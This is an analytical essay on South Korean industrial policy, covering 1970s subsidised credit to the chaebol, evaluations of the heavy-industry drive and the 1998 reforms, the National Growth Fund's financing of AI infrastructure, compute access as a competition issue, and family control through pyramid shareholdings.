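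Cheap loans also help the companies that get them outgrow those that don't. Suppose two companies each have 20 billion won of their own money and 80 billion won of debt, and each earns 20 percent a year on its assets before interest. The company that borrows at 20 percent pays 16 billion won in interest and keeps 4 billion, so its capital grows by 20 percent in a year. The one that borrows at 10 percent keeps 12 billion, so its capital grows by 60 percent. If both reinvest all their profits and keep the same ratio of debt to capital, after five years the company with the cheaper loans is 10.5 times its original size and the other is 2.5 times, although neither is better run. In practice, returns tend to fall as a company expands, so the gap would be smaller.

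The favoured owner also does not need to sell shares to outsiders to pay for this growth. Amsden observes that business groups in late-industrialising countries expanded quickly under their original owners because they borrowed instead of issuing new shares. Cheap debt therefore helped the founding families keep control as their companies grew.

### The industrial drive of the 1970s

In January 1973 Park announced the heavy and chemical industry drive, which targeted steel, non-ferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. His motives were largely military. The United States had withdrawn a third of its troops from South Korea by early 1971, and South Korea could not make most of its own weapons. Foreign lenders had doubted that heavy industry could succeed there. In 1969 the World Bank blocked an early steel mill because it had concluded that South Korea had no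 comparative advantage in steel.

The government steered loans, tax breaks and tariff exemptions to the six industries and developed industrial complexes for them, mostly in the southeast. By Choi and Levchenko's classification, heavy and chemical industries grew from 40 to 56 percent of manufacturing output between 1973 and 1979, and from 13 to 37 percent of exports. The drive ended because Park's intelligence chief assassinated him in October 1979. His successors abolished the special rates on policy loans and began to liberalise the banks.

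### Discipline, or favours in both directions

Many governments have subsidised industry with much worse results than South Korea. Amsden argues that South Korea did better because it attached conditions to its support and enforced them. Officials negotiated export targets with firms in virtually every industry. Exports are a good measure of performance because officials can count them easily and foreign customers have no reason to favour politically connected firms. The government also capped prices on goods from stockings to steel, which limited what a protected company could charge at home. The penalty for illegally moving capital abroad ranged from ten years in prison to death. Amsden accepts that corruption was pervasive and that no firm could become big without supporting the government, but she argues that poor performers were generally punished and only good ones rewarded.

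The political scientist David Kang argues in *Crony Capitalism* that politicians and businessmen traded favours for bribes, rather than the government exchanging subsidies for performance. He also argues that Park's bureaucracy was not substantially more independent than Ferdinand Marcos's in the Philippines. He cites Korean industry's chronic overcapacity as evidence that politics decided economic policy. He thinks the economy grew anyway because a small, stable set of political and business leaders were "mutual hostages". Neither side could take everything for itself, which made long-term agreements between them more reliable.

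Overcapacity is weaker evidence against discipline than Kang suggests. A company that must meet an export target and can borrow at less than the rate of inflation has good reason to build too much, and it can meet the target at a loss. Lane argues that defence strategy, not lobbying, determined which industries the drive promoted, but favours may still have influenced which companies got to build shipyards.

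Kang is more persuasive about how the arrangement changed. He argues that its success undermined the balance that had made rapid growth possible in the 1960s. The kind of discipline Amsden describes worked best while companies could borrow from few other places. After 1979 the government privatised banks and lifted limits on who could own other financial institutions. *Chaebols and Firm Dynamics in Korea* (Aghion, Guriev and Jo, 2019) describes how this let the chaebol finance investment through their own internal capital markets. The state lost much of its power to withhold credit from the groups, which kept the size they had reached with its help.

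### What the evaluations found

Lane compares the targeted industries with the rest of manufacturing before and after 1973. Relative to the rest, the targeted industries' output grew by more than 100 percent, and their labour productivity was more than 15 percent higher. He finds no sign that the drive crowded out investment elsewhere, and industries that bought from the targeted ones grew too. Some of the gains in export competitiveness appeared only after 1979. But his data end in 1986 and mostly describe whole industries, so they can't show whether the same companies remained dominant.

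To follow individual firms for longer, Choi and Levchenko collected loan contracts from the national archives and matched them with company accounts up to 2010. Because officials may have picked firms that were going to grow anyway, Choi and Levchenko use only the differences in credit that come from a firm's industry and location. They compare heavy industry with other industries in the targeted regions, then make the same comparison elsewhere. Doubling a firm's subsidised credit in the 1970s raised its sales growth between 1982 and 2009 by 8.3 percentage points, or about 0.3 points a year. The subsidised firms had become more productive and did not charge higher markups.

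This is the best evidence of a lasting effect, though it has weaknesses. Industry and location predict credit only weakly once the economists allow for spillovers from neighbouring firms, although tests designed for weak predictors still reject a zero effect. The long-term comparison also includes only firms with recorded sales in 2009 or 2010, so it omits companies that had collapsed by then.

Choi and Shim (2026), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, study the foreign technology that much of the credit paid for. They compare firms that acquired a technology with similar firms whose foreign partner cancelled the contract for reasons probably unrelated to the firm. Acquiring the technology raised a firm's sales by 61 percent. Other local firms in the same sector also sold 2.7 percent more for each percentage point increase in the share of firms that adopted. Because the data end in 1982,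 Choi and Shim rely on a model to argue that the change was permanent. In the model, each firm that adopts makes adoption more attractive to the next, and heavy manufacturing's share of GDP would have settled 27 percent lower without the subsidies.

Estimates of the overall benefit depend heavily on such models. Choi and Shim put the gain in national welfare at 14.6 percent, while Choi and Levchenko calculate that welfare would have been 3 to 4 percent lower without the drive.

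*The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy* (Kim, Lee and Shin, 2021) reports the least favorable results. In the targeted industries and regions, the largest tenth of plants produced 65 percent of value added in 1968 and 93 percent in 1978, while the figure elsewhere stayed around 82 percent. The average targeted plant became more productive, but production became concentrated in plants that were not necessarily the best, so overall productivity grew no faster than elsewhere. The paper estimates that productivity in the targeted industries and regions would have been 40 percent higher in 1980 if this misallocation had not worsened relative to other industries and regions. The misallocation eased after 1979 but stayed above its earlier level.

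A lasting gain in productivity is not entrenchment, because learning to build better ships does not stop other companies from building them. VoxDev's *The role of large firms in South Korea’s growth miracle* (2026) attributes the long-run size of the largest firms to productivity rather than subsidies. The top three firms' share of sales in each manufacturing sector rose from about 10 percent in 1972 to nearly 29 percent in 2011. Over the same period, their productivity rose from 2.3 to 8.8 times that of other firms, even though they had lost most of their preferential access to capital by the 1990s.

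That contrast is a little too simple, because if Choi and Levchenko are right that subsidised firms learned by producing more, some of the later productivity came from the subsidies. These studies also provide little evidence about the groups' relations with the government, since a firm can charge ordinary markups and still belong to a family whose requests ministers cannot refuse.

### From size to an expectation of rescue

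An implicit guarantee is an expectation, without any legal promise, that the state will cover a company's debts if the company cannot. It can make bad projects profitable for the company and its lenders because taxpayers bear the losses.

Suppose a project costs 100 billion won and a year later returns either 160 billion or 20 billion, with equal probability. The average return is 90 billion, so the project isn't worth building. A bank that wanted 110 billion back on average would have to demand 200 billion if the project succeeded, more than the project can earn. But a bank that expects the state to cover any shortfall will lend the full 100 billion at 10 percent. If the project succeeds, the company repays the bank 110 billion and keeps 50 billion. If it fails, the company loses nothing, and the state pays the 90 billion still owed to the bank. On average, the company gains 25 billion,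 the bank gains 10 billion and the state loses 45 billion.

Companies in the same chaebol guaranteed one another's debts, which strengthened the expectation that the government would rescue them. If a group's shipyard failed, its sister companies owed its unpaid debts, and they failed too if they could not pay. Ministers then had to consider the jobs in all of these companies and the health of the banks that had lent to them. Lenders also had precedents for expecting a rescue, since the government had rescued debtors in 1972 and bailed out failed companies after the oil shocks of that decade.

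With cheap credit and implicit guarantees, the chaebol invested heavily. Aghion and colleagues cite research showing that before the 1997 crisis, chaebol firms invested more than other firms with similar cash flow and profitability, and banks had weaker incentives to monitor them. Both differences shrank or disappeared after the crisis. The productivity of the chaebol's capital fell by half during the 1990s.

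Signs of trouble appeared earlier. *Productive Efficiency of Chaebols and Non-Chaebol Firms in Korea* (Lee, Ryu and Yoon, 2000) treats each group as a single company and, using accounts from 1986 to 1989, finds that the four largest chaebol were significantly less efficient than the average independent firm. This can be consistent with VoxDev's account of highly productive leaders, because VoxDev ranks individual companies and a group can contain one excellent company and many weak ones. Guarantees between affiliates also do the most harm in groups like that.

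At their peak in the mid to late 1990s, the 30 largest chaebol produced 16 percent of GDP, and the top five alone produced 10 percent. Several groups went bankrupt in early 1997, before the currency crisis that autumn. One of them, Hanbo Steel, had at least two billion dollars missing from its accounts. Insolvency then spread between affiliates because they had guaranteed one another's debts, and twice as many Korean companies went bankrupt in 1998 as in earlier years. The government borrowed from the International Monetary Fund and agreed to reforms that included ending these guarantees.

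Daewoo, one of the five largest groups, went bankrupt in 1999, so size did not guarantee a rescue. But the expectation of a rescue can still do harm, because banks have already lent the money by the time it is tested. The state can also repay the banks while the founding family loses its group. Future owners may then become more careful, but future lenders have little reason to.

Daewoo's fall also shows that even a very large chaebol could lose its position, though it took extreme circumstances. Aghion and colleagues note that reformers had already drawn up plans for more competition but needed the crisis and pressure from the IMF to get them adopted.

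### The National Growth Fund

The government now directs finance mainly through the National Growth Fund, which combines public and private money. The fund plans to provide 150 trillion won (about $113 billion) over five years to AI, batteries, biotechnology and other strategic sectors. It started in late 2025 and had provided more than 8 trillion won to AI-related firms by the end of November 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). The financial regulator plans more than 10 trillion won for such firms in 2027.

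The fund lends at low rates, buys shares directly and invests through other funds. By late November it had reportedly approved a total of 28.3 trillion won, close to its target of 30 trillion for the year. The latest round, which includes the Hyundai package, went almost entirely to business groups.

| Recipient | Business group | Package (billion won) | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMG AI Factory | Hyundai Motor | 2,204 | Shares and loans |
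| Korean Air | Hanjin | 1,100 | Loans |
| Doosan | Doosan | 530 | Loans |
| HD Hydrogen | HD Hyundai | 400 | Shares |
| NX3 Games | None | 95 | Investment through another fund |

The four groups account for 98 percent of this round, though the Hyundai figure includes money from its own affiliates and private lenders. One round may not be typical, and smaller firms may do better through the indirect funds. But the government has loosened the fund's limits for the largest projects. According to 류 (2026), *150조 국민성장펀드, D램 등 '메가 프로젝트' 한도 빗장 풀었다*, the change made almost unlimited funding possible for "mega projects" by companies such as Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix.

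The fund's shareholdings give the public part of any profit, which the cheap loans of the 1970s did not. But they also give the state a reason to prevent failure, because it could lose up to 1.2 trillion won on HMG AI Factory. Officials who approved the investment may prefer to make a second loan rather than admit that loss.

A good equivalent of the export target is also harder to find. Foreign customers decided whether a Korean shipyard had met its target. HMG AI Factory will serve only its own group, so no outside customer will show whether it uses its GPUs well or charges a sensible price. Requiring it to sell some capacity to unrelated firms would provide such a test and also help those firms.

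### Rich borrowers and short-lived chips

The case for subsidised credit was stronger in the 1970s because most companies couldn't raise money on reasonable terms. In Choi and Levchenko's model, subsidies help by easing this constraint, which lets firms produce and learn sooner. A company with plenty of cash might make the same investment without a subsidy, in which case the subsidy just transfers money to its shareholders.

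Samsung and SK are now extremely rich and plan to invest 2,000 trillion won over ten years, according to The Business Times' *Samsung, SK to invest 2,000 trillion won* (2026). That averages 200 trillion won a year, compared with 30 trillion a year from the National Growth Fund for all the companies it supports. The government can still influence the two groups through permits, electricity and tax, but threatening to withhold loans is much less effective than it was under Park. Smaller groups may still need the money, and even a rich company may want the state to share the risk of an unusually large project.

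The state now partly depends on the chaebol, too. *Why South Korea’s AI chip boom is a ‘serious concern’* (Park, 2026) reports that South Korea's nominal GDP was 17.1 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, with Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix at the centre of the boom. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, warned that the boom could be short-lived if only a small part of society benefited. Retailers, service companies and small businesses were already struggling to keep pace.

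South Korea already relied on Samsung Electronics in 2011. VoxDev estimates that GDP that year would have been about 7 percent lower if the company had developed like a typical firm of its age and industry.

Public finances also depend on the chipmakers. The cabinet's 2027 budget proposal raised spending by 12.8 percent to 820.9 trillion won and still projected revenue of 880.8 trillion, according to *Gov't bets big on AI, chips to break low-growth cycle* (Jun, 2026). A new Future Fund, due to start in 2027 with at least 200 trillion won, will put tax revenue from the chip boom into long-term investments, according to *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (The Korea Herald, 2026). This gives the government a strong interest in the two companies' success even if it never lends them anything. If demand for memory chips collapsed, government revenue would fall just as the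 companies became most likely to ask for help. Lenders could reasonably expect a rescue, though the state would have less money to pay for one.

Data centres are weaker collateral than steelworks because GPUs lose value much faster. Suppose HMG AI Factory spends all of its 2.2 trillion won on GPUs that lose their value evenly over five years. After one year they would be worth 1.76 trillion won, the same as the loans that helped pay for them. A steelworks of the same price with a life of 25 years would take five years to lose that much. Unless the company repays its loans quickly, its lenders will soon depend less on the hardware than on Hyundai's or the state's willingness to cover the debt.

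Rapid depreciation also limits how long one round of support can protect a company. A group that stops buying new chips loses its hardware lead within a few years, although its land, grid connections and trained staff last longer. If it needs public money for each new generation of chips, the government can change the terms or choose another recipient each time. Park's officials could do much the same whenever a loan came up for renewal, as long as the company had nowhere else to borrow.

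## Whether large groups hold back other firms

Cheap credit helped the chaebol grow, but their growth could have helped or harmed other firms. A large group may train its suppliers and spread new technology, but it may also absorb the loans, workers and customers that smaller rivals need. Two studies of Korean manufacturing seem to disagree about which effect was larger. One finds that South Korea would have been about a fifth poorer without the exceptional growth of its largest firms, while the other finds that independent firms did much better after the government curbed the chaebol in 1998.

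### What the largest firms added

*Superstars or Supervillains?* (Choi, Levchenko and colleagues, 2026) examines how South Korea would have developed if its biggest manufacturers had grown like ordinary ones. The study, summarised in a VoxDev article, follows the three largest firms in each of 11 manufacturing sectors from 1972 to 2011, when their share of manufacturing output nearly tripled.

The economists compare the actual economy with an imaginary one in which the leaders' productivity, foreign demand, and labour and capital costs change at the average rate for firms of similar age in the same sector. GDP in 2011 is 20.8 percent lower in the imaginary economy, and welfare, which depends on how much households consume and work, is 6.6 percent lower over the whole period. Most of the difference comes from the leaders' faster productivity growth. Removing only this advantage lowers GDP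 by 18.1 percent.

### Telling productivity from favours

This conclusion requires showing that the leaders grew because they produced efficiently, rather than because the state made their labour and capital cheap. In an earlier version of the paper, Choi, Levchenko and colleagues (2024) explain how their model distinguishes the two. When a firm becomes more productive, its shares of its sector's sales, workers and capital rise together. When a firm is subsidised to hire or invest, it uses more labour or capital than its sales would explain.

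In the simplest case, where no firm exports and all firms have the same power over prices and wages, the model's estimate is:

relative labour cost = (firm's share of sales ÷ firm's share of wages) ÷ (rivals' share of sales ÷ rivals' share of wages)

Suppose a firm makes 30 percent of a sector's sales and pays 30 percent of the sector's wages. Its ratio of sales to wages equals its rivals', so dividing its ratio by theirs gives 1, and the firm owes its size to productivity. If it pays 45 percent of the wages instead, the result is (30 ÷ 45) ÷ (70 ÷ 55), or about 0.52. The firm is hiring as if labour cost it about half what it costs its rivals, which suggests a subsidy. The full model makes the same comparison for capital and corrects for exports, returns to scale and market power.

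The economists also tested the opposite explanation by attributing all of the leaders' growth in the model to subsidies. To reach their actual sales that way, the leaders would have needed about 65 percent of the labour and capital by 2011, but they had around 30 percent. This is strong evidence that subsidies for labour and capital do not explain the leaders' size, but it does not rule out every kind of favour. A guaranteed government contract, for example, raises a firm's sales, workforce and capital together, so it would appear in the model as productivity.

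Kim (2024), in *Discussion of “Superstars or Supervillains?”*, points out that the model behind the subsidy estimates counts any unexplained demand or cost condition as a distortion. A firm with unusually skilled workers, or with high costs of changing the size of its factories, could look subsidised or taxed when it is neither.

The model also implies a risk for governments that pick champions, because an improvement in a heavily subsidised firm's own productivity can lower the productivity of its whole sector. The firm expands and draws labour and capital away from unsubsidised firms that would have used them better, and this loss can exceed the firm's own gain. Such losses seem to have been rare among South Korea's leading firms. According to VoxDev, firms that increased concentration while reducing GDP accounted for 0.1 percent of sales in 2010, compared with 21 percent for firms that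 increased both.

### What the other firms would have done

The main estimate assumes that the productivity of all other firms stays the same when the leaders shrink. This is a neutral starting point, but the disagreement about large groups is largely over whether it is true. The earlier version of the paper, whose main estimate was 18.9 percent rather than 20.8, tests several alternative assumptions.

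| Assumption about other firms | Change in 2011 GDP (%) |
|---|---|
| Their productivity does not change | −18.9 |
| New firms enter until average profits return to their actual level | −11.1 |
| Each sector's overall productivity stays at its actual level | −3.3 |
| They learn less because the leaders are less productive | −21 to −25 |

If other firms could have filled most of the gap, the leaders' contribution was small. Choi and colleagues think it more likely that other firms learned from the leaders, because firms' productivity tends to rise after that of the leaders in their sector. This is suggestive, but the same pattern would appear if a new technology reached the biggest firms first. They also checked whether large firms bought competitors to suppress them, and found no noticeable fall in the productivity of acquired companies. Few of the 771 mergers they examined involved close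 competitors, since the two companies were in different narrowly defined industries in 91 percent of them.

Turnover among the leading firms is less reassuring. New firms entering the top three added 3.9 percentage points to concentration between 1972 and 1982, but almost nothing over the next three decades. A firm in the top three had a 91 percent chance of being there a year later and a more than 45 percent chance of being there 38 years later. If every leader had faced the same 9 percent risk of dropping out each year and none had returned, only about 3 percent would have remained after 38 years. A core of firms was therefore much more secure than the annual figure suggests. These firms may have stayed better than their rivals, but entrenchment would produce the same pattern.

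The model cannot settle that question. As Kim notes, it fixes the number of large firms and has no effective entry or exit, so it is poorly suited to studying rivals that never got started. It also treats each company in a chaebol as a separate firm, so it does not measure what a company gains from its affiliates' loans or guarantees.

The model's most important limit for studying the balance of power is its assumption that a single representative household owns every firm. An extra won of profit therefore has the same effect on that household whichever company earns it. The model can estimate how much income the leaders added, but not how families, workers and outside shareholders divided it, or what political influence came with it.

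### The reforms of 1998

Aghion and colleagues study what happened to other firms when the chaebol lost some of their advantages. Before the 1997 crisis, guarantees and subsidies between affiliates made it harder for independent firms to borrow. After the crisis, the government ended the guarantees and made the chaebol cut their debts to less than twice their equity, publish consolidated accounts and improve their governance. It raised the limit on foreign ownership of Korean companies from 26 percent to 55 percent by the end of 1998. Between 1998 and 2000, it also issued three times as many corrective orders under competition law as before the crisis and imposed 25 times as much in surcharges.

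The economists use a difference-in-differences method, which compares how much two kinds of industry changed rather than how they differed to begin with. Their main equation is:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + β₁ Postₜ + β₂ (Shareᵢ × Postₜ) + uᵢₜ

Y is an outcome, such as productivity, in industry i and year t. α is a constant for each industry that captures its permanent characteristics. Post is 0 before 1998 and 1 afterwards, so β₁ measures the change in an industry with no chaebol. Share is the chaebol's average share of the industry's sales before the crisis, and u is everything the equation leaves unexplained. β₂, the main coefficient, measures the additional change in industries that the chaebol had dominated. If the groups had been holding other firms back, those firms' productivity should have risen most in these industries, and β₂ should be positive.

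The data come from an annual census of every manufacturing plant with at least five employees, from 1992 to 2003. The census is anonymous, so the economists used founding dates, industries, locations and sales to identify plants belonging to the 30 largest groups. They found 78.5 percent of the chaebol firms. The rest were presumably counted as independent firms, which would blur the comparison somewhat.

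### How independent firms responded

The table covers only independent firms. It applies the coefficients in the 2019 draft to an industry where the chaebol had 32 percent of sales, the average before the crisis. Total factor productivity is the output a firm gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

| Change after the crisis | Industries with no chaebol | Industry with a 32% chaebol share |
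|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | +22% | +35% |
| Output per worker | +41% | +57% |
| Employment | −12% | +2% |
| New plants' share of sales | +7.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Closing plants' share of sales | +9.4 points | +5.4 points |

The difference in productivity is large, and β₂ is clearly distinguishable from zero (0.465, with a standard error of 0.171). Aghion and colleagues say productivity grew twice as fast in these industries as in industries without chaebol. For industries without chaebol, their comparison uses a 17 percent increase, extrapolated to a chaebol share of zero from industries that had some. Industries with no chaebol actually gained 22 percent, so the advantage is smaller than they report.

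The chaebol's output per worker rose too, but their total factor productivity did not rise more in the industries they had dominated. They seem to have produced more per worker mainly by using more capital. They also cut jobs most in those industries, by about a quarter in the example above.

The results for entry fit the theory less well. New plants gained market share in all kinds of industry, but they gained least where the chaebol had been strongest. If the groups had been the main barrier to newcomers, new plants would probably have gained most in those industries. Those industries may need such large factories that few firms could enter under any rules. The reforms seem to have helped existing independent firms there more than newcomers.

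Before the crisis, the number of new patents grew by about 9 percent a year among chaebol firms and 8 percent among independent firms. Afterwards, chaebol patenting stopped growing, while independent firms' patenting jumped to about two and a half times its previous level and then grew by 19 percent a year. However, independent firms' patenting did not accelerate significantly more in chaebol-dominated industries, so the acceleration may have had causes unrelated to the groups.

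In their published 2021 article, Aghion and colleagues confirm the findings on productivity, entry and patents. They also report that chaebol firms' markups, the amount by which their prices exceed their costs, fell substantially, as they should under stronger competition, and especially where the groups had been dominant. But the 2019 draft had found that chaebol markups rose on average, so the markup result probably depends more than the others on the estimation method.

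The main difficulty with the study is that the reforms coincided with a severe recession. Recessions close weak firms, which raises average productivity. That probably does not explain the extra gain in chaebol-dominated industries, because fewer independent plants closed there. The fall in the won is a more plausible explanation. It made Korean exports cheaper, and independent firms in chaebol-dominated industries may have benefited more than others, either as exporters or as suppliers to the groups. The study shows that productivity was not already rising faster in these industries before 1998, but that does not rule out the effect of a shock that year.

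The study also can't show which of the reforms mattered most, because they all took effect within a short time. Access to loans, foreign competition and the fear of fines could each have changed how the chaebol and their rivals behaved.

However, chaebol plants' share of manufacturing sales fell only from 35.4 percent in 1997 to 34.6 percent in 2003. Anyone judging the reforms by a concentration index based on these figures would have concluded that they had failed, even as independent firms were becoming much more productive.

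### How both studies can be right

The two studies answer different questions. Choi and colleagues measure the kind of loss in total output that would occur if a leading firm grew only as fast as its rivals. Suppose a leading firm produces 20 units and its rivals 80, and forty years later the leader produces 100 and the rivals 160, a total of 260. If the leader had only doubled its output, as its rivals did, the total would have been 200, or 23 percent less.

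Now suppose the leader's group had also taken most of the available bank loans, and that with fair access to credit the rivals would have produced 200 units, bringing the total to 300. The country is better off than with an ordinary leader, but worse off than with the same leader and open access to credit. Aghion and colleagues' evidence suggests that something like this second gap, the loss from restricted credit, existed by the 1990s.

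Timing probably explains more of the difference. Aghion and colleagues argue that a country far behind the technological frontier can grow by investing heavily in technology that others have invented, and that business groups are good at organising such investment. As the country approaches the frontier, its growth depends more on new ideas, and therefore on competition and new firms. The groups that succeeded under the old system then have reasons to resist the change. Newcomers often displaced the leaders in the 1970s but did so much less afterwards, which fits this account. An article about *Superstars or Supervillains?* in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's online magazine, similarly says that the rise of corporate giants can contribute to growth "at least in their early years".

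South Korea's AI programme is partly an attempt to catch up, which strengthens the case for large groups. Building a data centre with imported GPUs resembles building a steelworks with imported furnaces. Training models resembles it less, because methods change quickly and a start-up such as Motif could beat much larger competitors on benchmarks. A policy that suits construction could therefore harm model development if the groups that build the data centres also decide who gets the compute.

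### Compute as a way to exclude rivals

A company that owns a cloud and also sells AI models supplies compute to some of its competitors. Economists call such a company vertically integrated because it operates at more than one stage of production. It can hold rivals back by charging them more for compute, making them wait for it, or giving them lower priority.

Suppose a cloud company spends 2,000 won to provide an hour of GPU time and charges 3,000. A start-up needs one hour to serve each of its million customers, who pay 5,000 won each. It takes in 5 billion won, pays 3 billion for compute and 1 billion for staff and research, and keeps 1 billion. If the cloud company raises its price to 4,500 won, the start-up makes a loss of half a billion won and eventually closes.

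The cloud company also loses something, namely the 1 billion won it used to earn from its tenant. But it earns 3,000 won from every customer who switches to its own model, so it comes out ahead if more than a third of them do. In general, exclusion pays if

d × (P − c) > r − c

where d is the share of customers who switch, P the price they pay, r the rental price of the compute each one needs, and c the cost of providing it.

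This assumes that the GPUs the start-up rents would otherwise stand idle. If other tenants are waiting, the cloud company can rent the same hours to them for 3,000 won and loses nothing by refusing the start-up. Each customer who then switches to the cloud company's own model pays 5,000 won for an hour that would otherwise rent for 3,000, so the company gains 2,000. Refusing the start-up is therefore profitable even if only a few customers switch. A shortage of GPUs removes the main cost of turning away a rival, and such shortages are a common reason for governments to start a buildout.

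A well-known objection is that the cloud company may do better by keeping its rival in business and charging it more. At 4,000 won an hour, the start-up can just cover its costs and the cloud company earns 2 billion won from it. If the cloud company has idle GPUs, excluding the start-up earns it more only if more than two-thirds of the start-up's customers switch. But a start-up with no profit can't invest in a better model or its own data centre, so it is unlikely to become a serious threat. The cloud company may also prefer exclusion if it expects the start-up to move to another supplier later.

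Competition from other suppliers limits both strategies. If a second cloud offers similar GPUs for 3,100 won, the start-up will leave, unless moving its data and software would cost more than it would save. The danger is greatest when one company controls most of the spare capacity, as SK might if it builds everything planned for it in the second phase of the data-centre programme.

Delay can harm a firm as much as a high price, and it is harder to prove. SK Telecom's first tournament model took 73 days to train. With half as many GPUs, it would have taken about 146 days if speed fell in proportion, leaving roughly five weeks of a six-month round for testing and improvement instead of fifteen. A smaller team may therefore lose even if it pays the same hourly price as everyone else.

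Priority affects models already in use. When demand peaks, a cloud company can serve its own model first and let its tenants' customers wait. Users will probably blame the slower model rather than the data centre behind it. All of this can have innocent explanations, since any cloud has to ration its GPUs somehow, and a company that bought them at its own risk has a reasonable claim to use them, though a weaker one if the public paid for part of them.

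The first round of South Korea's tournament created this kind of dependence, because the government rented GPUs from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams. There is no public evidence that either company used its position against them, and Upstage and LG both advanced. But the government was the customer and could have penalised a supplier that misbehaved. A start-up that rents compute on its own has much less leverage, so rules on access may matter as much as the number of GPUs.

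### Concentration along the supply chain

Exclusion is a greater danger if AI markets tend towards a few companies anyway, and Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that they may. Training a leading model has a very high fixed cost, while serving one more user costs little by comparison, so a company with many users has a lower average cost per user. A general model also gives its developer an advantage in several markets at once because it serves many purposes. Korinek and Vipra describe competition between the leading developers as fierce, but they worry that one of them could come to dominate the market and that vertically integrated companies could disadvantage their rivals.

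Market concentration differs greatly between stages of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives an HHI of 10,000. SK Hynix, Samsung and America's Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, so the HHI would be above 3,000 even if their shares were equal. The figures are much lower further along the chain. Akimitsu's HHIs for cloud services and for developers of frontier models, counted by organisation, are both below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Epoch AI's estimate for the five largest owners of compute implies an HHI of at least 1,000.

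The low figures for clouds and models are only partly reassuring, because each index covers one stage and doesn't show whether the same company operates at several. Suppose five cloud providers each have 20 percent of their market and ten developers each have 10 percent of model sales. The indices are 2,000 and 1,000. If each cloud provider buys one developer, neither index changes, but the five remaining independent developers now rent all their compute from competitors. In South Korea, for example, SK makes memory, trains a model and plans to build most of the new data centres.

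The Korea Fair Trade Commission, the national competition authority, examined these links in its December 2024 policy report, *Generative AI and Competition*. It identified the cost of chips and computing infrastructure, the need for data and the shortage of specialists as barriers to entry. It warned that companies active at several stages could restrict rivals' access to essential inputs or tie their AI products to services that customers already use. It also noted that partnerships and the hiring of key staff can have effects similar to those of a merger. The report was a market study and did not establish that any company had broken the law.

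The commission wrote it before the government announced its main AI programmes, when the most obvious risks came from American cloud and chip companies. The buildout could reduce dependence on those companies while giving Korean groups a similar position at home. Market shares would give poor warning of this, just as they were a poor guide to the effects of the 1998 reforms. Prices, waiting times and refusals would be more informative, especially if the commission could compare those for a group's own developers with those for its competitors.

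## How a family controls a group with a small stake

A founding family usually has the final say over who gets a chaebol's GPUs, though it has paid for only a small part of the group. The controlling families of South Korea's large groups directly own 3.5 percent of their companies' shares on average, according to *대기업 총수일가 지분 3.5%인데 내부지분율 61.4%…공정위 "소유·지배 괴리* (김, 2026). Shares held by affiliates and other insiders bring the total to 61.4 percent. The families can therefore win most shareholder votes with shares that their companies own in one another.

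### Pyramids and loops

Suppose the family at the top of a control pyramid owns 25 percent of company A, A owns 30 percent of B, and B owns 20 percent of C. If thousands of small investors hold the other shares, each stake is probably large enough to choose the board of the company below, so the family controls all three. But outside shareholders take most of the profit at every step:

family's share of profits = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

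Here s₁ is the family's stake in the top company, and each later s is one company's stake in the next. The family's indirect stake in C is 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.20, or 1.5 percent. Control doesn't shrink this way, because it requires only that each stake be large enough to control the company it is held in.

| Company | Who owns the controlling stake | Family's share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| A | Family, 25% | 25% |
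| B | A, 30% | 7.5% |
| C | B, 20% | 1.5% |
| D, wholly owned | C, 100% | 1.5% |
| D, half owned | C, 50% | 0.75% |

The last two rows matter for the AI buildout. Suppose C has 10 trillion won to put into D. If C must own all of D, then D has 10 trillion won of capital. If C has to own only half, outside investors can add another 10 trillion won, and the family controls a company twice the size. The family's indirect contribution is 150 billion won in both cases.

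The SK group's real stakes are close to these invented ones. The Korea Times' *Will new shareholding rule encourage conglomerates' investments?* reports that SK Inc., the group's holding company, owned 31.5 percent of SK Square, an investment company, which owned 20.07 percent of the memory chip maker SK Hynix. SK Inc. was therefore entitled to about 6.3 percent of SK Hynix's profits. Controlling shareholders of Korean holding companies own an average of 24.8 percent of the holding company's shares, according to Asia Business Daily. Someone with that stake in SK Inc. would be entitled to about 1.6 percent of SK Hynix's profits.

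Control also extends to SK Hynix's US AI arm, HYAICO. SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, is to chair its board, and SK Hynix plans to invest up to $10 billion in AI through the company, according to The Korea Times' *SK Group chairman to chair board of SK hynix's US AI arm* (2026).

In circular shareholding, a company lower in the chain also owns shares in one above it. If C spends its cash on 20 percent of A, buying from outside investors, the family can vote 45 percent of A's shares instead of 25 without spending its own money. The family's share of A's profits rises only from 25 to 25.3 percent. Hyundai Motor Group long relied on a loop in which Hyundai Mobis owned shares in Hyundai Motor, Hyundai Motor in Kia, and Kia in Hyundai Mobis. Mutual shareholdings in Japan's keiretsu had a similar effect, but they protected managers rather than a family.

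### Reading the official figures

The Korea Fair Trade Commission's 3.5 percent average for families' direct stakes understates what they earn from their groups. Suppose A, B and C have equal share capital, and the family directly owns 25 percent of A and nothing of the others. Its average direct stake is 8.3 percent, and the average insider stake, which also counts shares held by affiliates, is 25 percent. The family's average share of the profits is 11.3 percent, because it also earns something through A and B. The official 3.5 percent does show how heavily families' control depends on shares that affiliates own.

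*현금 대신 주식으로"···대기업 주식보상 약정 66% 급증, 삼성 '최다'* (김, 2026) gives the latest figures, which cover 3,293 companies in 89 groups with a controlling person. The figures have hardly changed from a year earlier, when families directly owned 3.7 percent and insiders about 62 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission Releases Status of Share Ownership*.

Families also control many companies without taking a seat on the board. Asia Business Daily's *Heads Retreat, Boards Rendered Powerless* reports that family members were directors at 518 of 2,844 companies with a controlling shareholder, or 18.2 percent. A chairman who gives instructions without sitting on the board is harder to hold responsible for the results.

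### Why the gap matters

A family with a small share of one company's profits and a large share of another's can gain by moving money between them. Suppose C pays 100 billion won too much for software from a company that the family owns outright. The family loses 1.5 billion won as an indirect shareholder of C and gains 100 billion as the owner of the supplier. In general:

family's gain = T × (r − p)

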